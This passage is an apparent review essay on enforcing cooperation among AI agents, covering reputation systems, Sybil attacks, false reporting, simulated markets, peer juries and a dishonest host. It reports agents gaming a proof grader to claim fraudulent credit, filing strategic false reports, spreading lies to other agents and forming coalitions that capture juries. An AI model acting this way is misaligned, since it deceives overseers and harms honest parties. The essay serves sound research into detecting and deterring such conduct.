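Stronger models have come out since the six in the test. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. All except GPT-4o still defected essentially every time in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a device is still needed. The researchers tried another device rather than rerunning the four. They told each model how similar its decisions were to the other player's. A model that expects its partner to choose as it does may cooperate, because it is then choosing between 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

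In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one of Kundu and colleagues' 16 versions of this method scored higher than repetition did in CoopEval (1.80 points per player against 1.77), and none reached mediation (1.83) or contracts (1.84). Kundu and colleagues rank their best versions level with contracts and some others just above mediation, but they compare their Prisoner's Dilemma results with averages over all four of CoopEval's games. Even the comparison within the Prisoner's Dilemma is rough, because the two studies used different models.

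Newer models may not have stable habits to measure, either. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) reports that changing how a task is framed, or which role the prompt suggests, can dramatically change how current models treat each other. It adds that repetition may work less well if an agent doesn't care about the reputation of its own future continuations. CoopEval's prompts largely avoided this problem by telling each model to maximise its total points over all rounds. Without that instruction, an agent might have less reason to give up a point now to do better in a later round.

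## Enforcement under attack in a marketplace and a research swarm

In CoopEval and most other experiments so far, the software gave every agent one identity, kept an accurate record of its moves and enforced the rules for free. Agents that deal with strangers on the internet have none of these safeguards unless somebody builds them, and some agents will try to exploit them.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists eight conditions for a working reputation system. A rated agent must keep the same identity, behave consistently and deal with others repeatedly. Starting again under a new identity must be expensive. Others must be able to see or hear about what the agent did, and both they and the agent must remember it. A bad reputation must also hurt the agent, and onlookers must learn from its example. Most of these conditions matter for the other devices too. Grim trigger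 can't deter a defector that comes back under a new name, and nobody can collect a fine from an agent that has disappeared or owns nothing.

Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not meet these conditions. An operator can swap an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory without changing its name. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and a bad rating does not change the model's weights. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and recommend rules that limit in advance what agents can do.

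That conclusion seems too strong if the reputation belongs to whoever operates the agent. A company can replace all its staff, but its owners still lose money when customers leave, so they have a reason to fix whatever went wrong. The argument works better against systems that rate an agent without linking it to anyone who would bear the loss.

### New names and fake praise

Suppose newcomers start with a clean record, and an agent loses f points each time it takes a new identity. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that defects in every round and changes its name after each one earns 3 − f a round, while a cooperator earns 2. If f is below 1, defecting earns more than cooperating, however accurate the records are and however much the agents value the future.

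Alternatively, established agents could defect against a newcomer in its first round and trust it afterwards if it cooperated. An established agent that defects gains 1 point in that round, but has to start again under a new name and gets 0 instead of 2 in the next. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if δ is at least 0.5. However, every honest newcomer also loses 2 points, while its partner gains only 1. As Hu and colleagues note, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that no equilibrium does better than making newcomers accept such a loss when agents can freely create new identities.

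An agent can also register many identities and have them endorse it, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this attack and suggests tying every identity to a verified person or organisation, so that the system can disregard endorsements that all come from the same one.

Open registries don't do this. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents' identities, feedback and checks on their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the first trust layer for agent economies that anyone can join, in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* According to measurements cited in *AgentValve* (2026), feedback in these registries rarely came with declared evidence that the two parties had dealt with each other. A single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent's score above 90, a plausible threshold for trust. The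 median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.4 cents on BNB Chain.

Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful rating rule can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike. One way around this is to calculate ratings separately for each buyer. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by tracing payments that connect it to the buyer's existing trusted network. One of its methods uses maximum flow, which treats payments like pipes of different widths. An attacker can build wide pipes between its own identities, but the flow that reaches them from the buyer's network can't exceed the combined width of the pipes leading in.

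They tested their methods on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million. Manipulating ratings cost simulated attackers 20 percent of what the targeted buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard recommendation method. But the average payment was about nine cents, so 20 percent of a buyer's spending may still be a small sum.

### False reports

Nowak's condition for reputation assumed that nobody mistakes a cooperator for a defector. Suppose instead that agents wrongly refuse to help a cooperator with probability e. Among cooperators, each then earns (1 − e)(b − c) per meeting, while a lone defector still earns b(1 − q). Cooperation does better if

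(1 − e)(b − c) > b(1 − q).

With b = 2 and c = 1, this means q > (1 + e)/2. If slander makes agents refuse one cooperator in five, they have to recognise defectors more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without slander. An attacker can also lower q with fake praise.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language models would file false reports. Their agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services or fished in a shared lake for 15 rounds. Half the agents were "bad". In some runs the researchers had prompted them to win at all costs, and in others had fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the task. At first, any report removed its target from the game.

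In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the same models mostly reported real offenders, probably because an overfishing competitor reduces everyone's catch. This suggests they used reports strategically rather than at random.

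Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A score of 1 means a rule removes offenders no better than chance.

| Rule | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Remove the target | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small model checks the report; remove the target if it is valid | 0.92 | 5.07 |
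| Backfire | Same check, but remove the reporter if the report is false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Check only when reports, weighted by the reporters' reliability, reach a threshold | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. But Backfire did better in all three settings when bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system, because an agent that filed a false report risked being removed. Backfire's weakness is that it punishes honest mistakes in the same way.

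RepVote estimates a reporter's reliability as (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v is the number of valid reports it has made and f is the number of false ones. A new reporter starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check alone. An agent can exploit this rule by mixing false reports with easy, accurate ones. If half its reports are false, its reliability never falls below 0.5, so two such agents together can always trigger a check.

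Counting each false report three times lowers the floor to 0.25. EscRepVote instead increases the penalty with each false report. With a factor of 3, the first counts 3 times, the second 6 times and the third 9 times. The table applies all three formulas to an agent that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

| Reports so far | Half false: equal / triple / growing | One in ten false: equal / triple / growing |
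|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 / 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.85 / 0.73 / 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.51 / 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 0.75 / 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.75 / 0.22 |

Growing penalties quickly silence the manipulator, but they eventually also silence a reporter that is right 90 percent of the time. After 40 reports, that reporter can no longer trigger a check alone. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show much of this problem, but a system that runs for years would have to forgive old mistakes.

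### Ratings that fade

Cairn, a public rating service for agents and the tools they use, forgets very quickly. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe how it works. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating s between 0 and 1. Let G be the sum of all the ratings s, and B the sum of all the shortfalls 1 − s. Each rating loses half its weight every three days. The score is

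c × (1 + G)/(2 + G + B) + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = (G + B)/(G + B + 3).

The quantity c measures confidence. Something with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and zero confidence. One rating of the lowest possible value reduces the score only to 0.458, so a single slanderer can do little damage.

Ten worst-possible ratings would lower the score to 0.18. But if nobody submits another rating for 12 days, it climbs back to 0.48. A defector can therefore repair its reputation just by waiting, without a new identity or good conduct, although it loses nearly two weeks of business. Fading also helps, because old praise can't protect an agent for long after it starts behaving badly. In simulations, Cairn caught 95 percent of agents that behaved well for a while and then started giving wrong answers.

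Other simulations exposed a problem with refusing to deal with badly rated agents. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified liars using F1, which is 1 if a system finds every liar and accuses nobody else. Cairn's F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose partners in proportion to their ratings, but 0.07 when they dealt only with partners above a minimum rating. The strict filter stopped anyone from gathering new evidence against the liars.

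Cairn also depends on an honest majority. Slanderers did almost no damage while they were a minority of raters, but as they approached half, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents. Beyond about the same point, Cairn also failed to detect colluding groups that praised each other. Since Cairn counts raters by their identities, one operator with enough identities could become the majority.

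Warnings are also harder to find than recommendations. Chard and colleagues searched 933 real ratings by task. The right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 34 percent of the time if its ratings were mostly bad, and 72 percent of the time otherwise. So an agent that finds no warning about a tool can't conclude that the tool is safe.

### Eight versions of one market

Ng and Shen tested a public score alongside seven other conditions in their simulated marketplace. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. The agents traded with seven to nine neighbours over 200 rounds. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen prompted each agent to care only about its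 own total.

The researchers added 4 programs that always cheated after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. By the end, these programs made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows points per honest agent.

| Condition | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completed a trade if both sides delegated it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
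| Choice of neighbours | Agents could cut links and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Automatic warnings, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No added device | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party in breach paid the other 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public score | Everyone saw a running average of each agent's conduct | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
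| Court | Victims could file complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents could spend 1 point to remove 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Every condition included repeated play, since agents saw their past trades with each partner. This may be why the market held up fairly well without any added device. Honest agents' earnings were only 11 percent lower in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, although almost half the traders were cheats by then.

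Most of the ranking was in place before the first cheat arrived, so it only partly reflects how well each device resisted attack. It also reflects how each device affected trade among ordinary self-interested agents. Mediation did well in both respects, since earnings under it rose in every period. The mediator charged nothing, and agents used it for 57.8 percent of trades. Earnings under the regulator were lower but more evenly spread, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of 0.068, compared with 0.221 under mediation.

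Agents made little use of contracts and often broke them. They completed 2,717 trades under contracts, 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with messages only. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let another 725 expire without an answer. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, about one in five. The penalty, fixed at 6 points whatever the stakes, may also be too small for large trades. Contracts did best of the mechanisms in CoopEval, but there they required only one round of proposals and votes before a small game.

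Ng and Shen blame the poor result for sanctions on second-order free riding, and the poor result for the court on its filing fee and fines for false complaints. A victim paid 1 point to file and received 3 if it won, but lost 2 more if the court rejected the complaint, so filing was worthwhile if it had at least a 60 percent chance of winning. But if agents had just left sanctions and complaints unused, they should have earned about as much as agents with messages only. Instead, they earned roughly 40 percent less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats were added. Something else must have hurt them, perhaps sanctions against honest agents or time taken away from trading. Chance could also have contributed, since Ng and Shen ran each condition only once.

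They then replaced the simple cheats with language models and revised the models' instructions six times to do more damage to the market with mediation. The strongest version combined many tempting offers with messages that added unverifiable accusations to true facts about past trades. Honest agents traded less with each other and earned 13.3 percent less in total than they had against the simple cheats.

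The market survived, but it's unclear how much mediation helped, because Ng and Shen did not report the same attack without it. The size of the damage is also uncertain, because they ran each version only once. Honest agents' earnings rose by 14 percent when the attackers had the mildest instructions. Ng and Shen suggest that these attackers provided extra trade, but a difference of this size may be chance.

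The attack worked as far as it did because agents believed claims they couldn't check. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, found the same weakness in agents that scheduled meetings for professors and students. One agent falsely told another that a commitment had fallen through. When both ran on GPT-5.4, the second agent believed it every time, but the lie worked much less often in pairs that included Claude Opus 4.8. Chugh and colleagues propose a shared system in which a base layer establishes who each agent is and a top layer investigates and punishes misconduct.

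### Objectors who could not punish

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described a group of agents that had a shared record and many willing critics but no enforcer. The Next Web covered the case in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. They could send messages, post on a public board and study every accepted proof in a shared library. The first agent to submit an accepted proof got permanent credit for the problem.

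The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the grading software. Others learned the trick from the library, and within about half an hour the group had "solved" the remaining 34. The Next Web reports that 9 percent of the agents cheated readily, another 5 percent cheated after first refusing, and 62 percent, the largest group, never noticed.

The prompt included a warning that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it. Some agents decided that this was a bluff after seeing others cheat without consequences. They were right, so the warning was not a credible threat. Honesty also became a greater disadvantage over time, because each fraudulent proof removed a problem that an honest agent might have solved.

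The remaining 24 percent of agents objected unprompted. Some examined the library and warned others, some refused to continue, and some asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit. Their complaints went to a channel that nobody read until the run was over. They could identify the offenders because all the proofs were public, but they had no way to remove a proof or expel anyone.

### Juries and coalitions

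Google DeepMind's follow-up study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, released on December 4, 2026, gave agents those powers. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports on more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Again, 100 agents worked on 71 conjectures, but most ran on newer Gemini 4 models. Without governance, 44 to 50 percent of proofs were fraudulent, close to the 34 out of 71 in the earlier case. With governance, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

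This worked until a dishonest coalition made up about half the population. The coalition could then take over the juries and expel honest agents.

A simple calculation shows why the danger rises so steeply near one half. Suppose the system draws jurors at random from a large population and a majority decides. The table gives the chance that coalition members form the majority of a jury. (The jury sizes are illustrative, not those in the study.)

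| Coalition's share of the population | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries protect honest agents while the coalition is a minority, but put them at greater risk once it is a majority. The coalition can also increase its share by expelling honest agents. A coalition of 48 agents out of 100 becomes a majority after expelling five. If agents can create new identities freely, a coalition can reach one half without expelling anyone.

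EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted capture better than ordinary peer juries. This makes sense if the coalition can't place its own members on them, but somebody then has to choose the jurors and keep them honest. Mathematics is also easier for any jury to judge, because software can settle whether a proof is valid if the checking is sound. A jury has much less evidence when it must decide whether a trader delivered poor work on purpose.

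### Prevention, punishment and a dishonest host

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the enforcer itself cheats. In their simulated town, ten agents running on a Grok model could talk, work, vote and commit four kinds of crime, including theft and arson. In one condition, the software blocked every crime before it took effect. In two others, agents could report a crime afterwards, and the software punished the offender if the report was proven. Proof relied either on witnesses, which worked 6.5 to 48.6 percent of the time depending on the crime, or on a signed record of every action, which always proved a true report.

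The table gives totals over five runs of three simulated days each.

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against agents that had reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

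Anchor, an agent with instructions in its profile to create conflict, committed most of the crimes. It did not treat the penalty as a loss. Being reported seemed only to give it more of the conflict it sought, and it took revenge on agents that had reported it.

Punishment was also very unlikely. Even with perfect records, only 11 of 260 crimes led to a proven report, because victims had to go to a police station and rarely did. At that rate, a fine would have to be about 24 times what the offender gained to cancel the gain on average. The other agents still committed fewer crimes when punishment was possible, which is some evidence of deterrence, though the numbers are small and varied a lot between runs.

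In a further study, where victims could report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92 percent of reports and witnesses proved 42 percent. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs, but punished agents typically committed their next crime within one simulated hour.

Prevention is a "hard" commitment device in Dafoe and colleagues' sense, because it removes the option to defect. Its zero crime rate therefore mostly confirms that the software worked and is little evidence about the agents. Prevention also covers only rules that software can apply mechanically. Software can block a theft, but it can't reliably detect misleading messages, which the strongest attack in Ng and Shen's market relied on.

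In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the central system. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept sending reports to the dishonest host, and no agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it.

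Hyland-Wood and colleagues then replaced the host with a shared record, in which each organisation checked every action for itself. The same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, though they registered their plans in advance and published all the runs. The agents could not attack the protocol itself, so the experiment shows that the protocol stops a dishonest host from bending the rules, but not how well it would withstand an attack.
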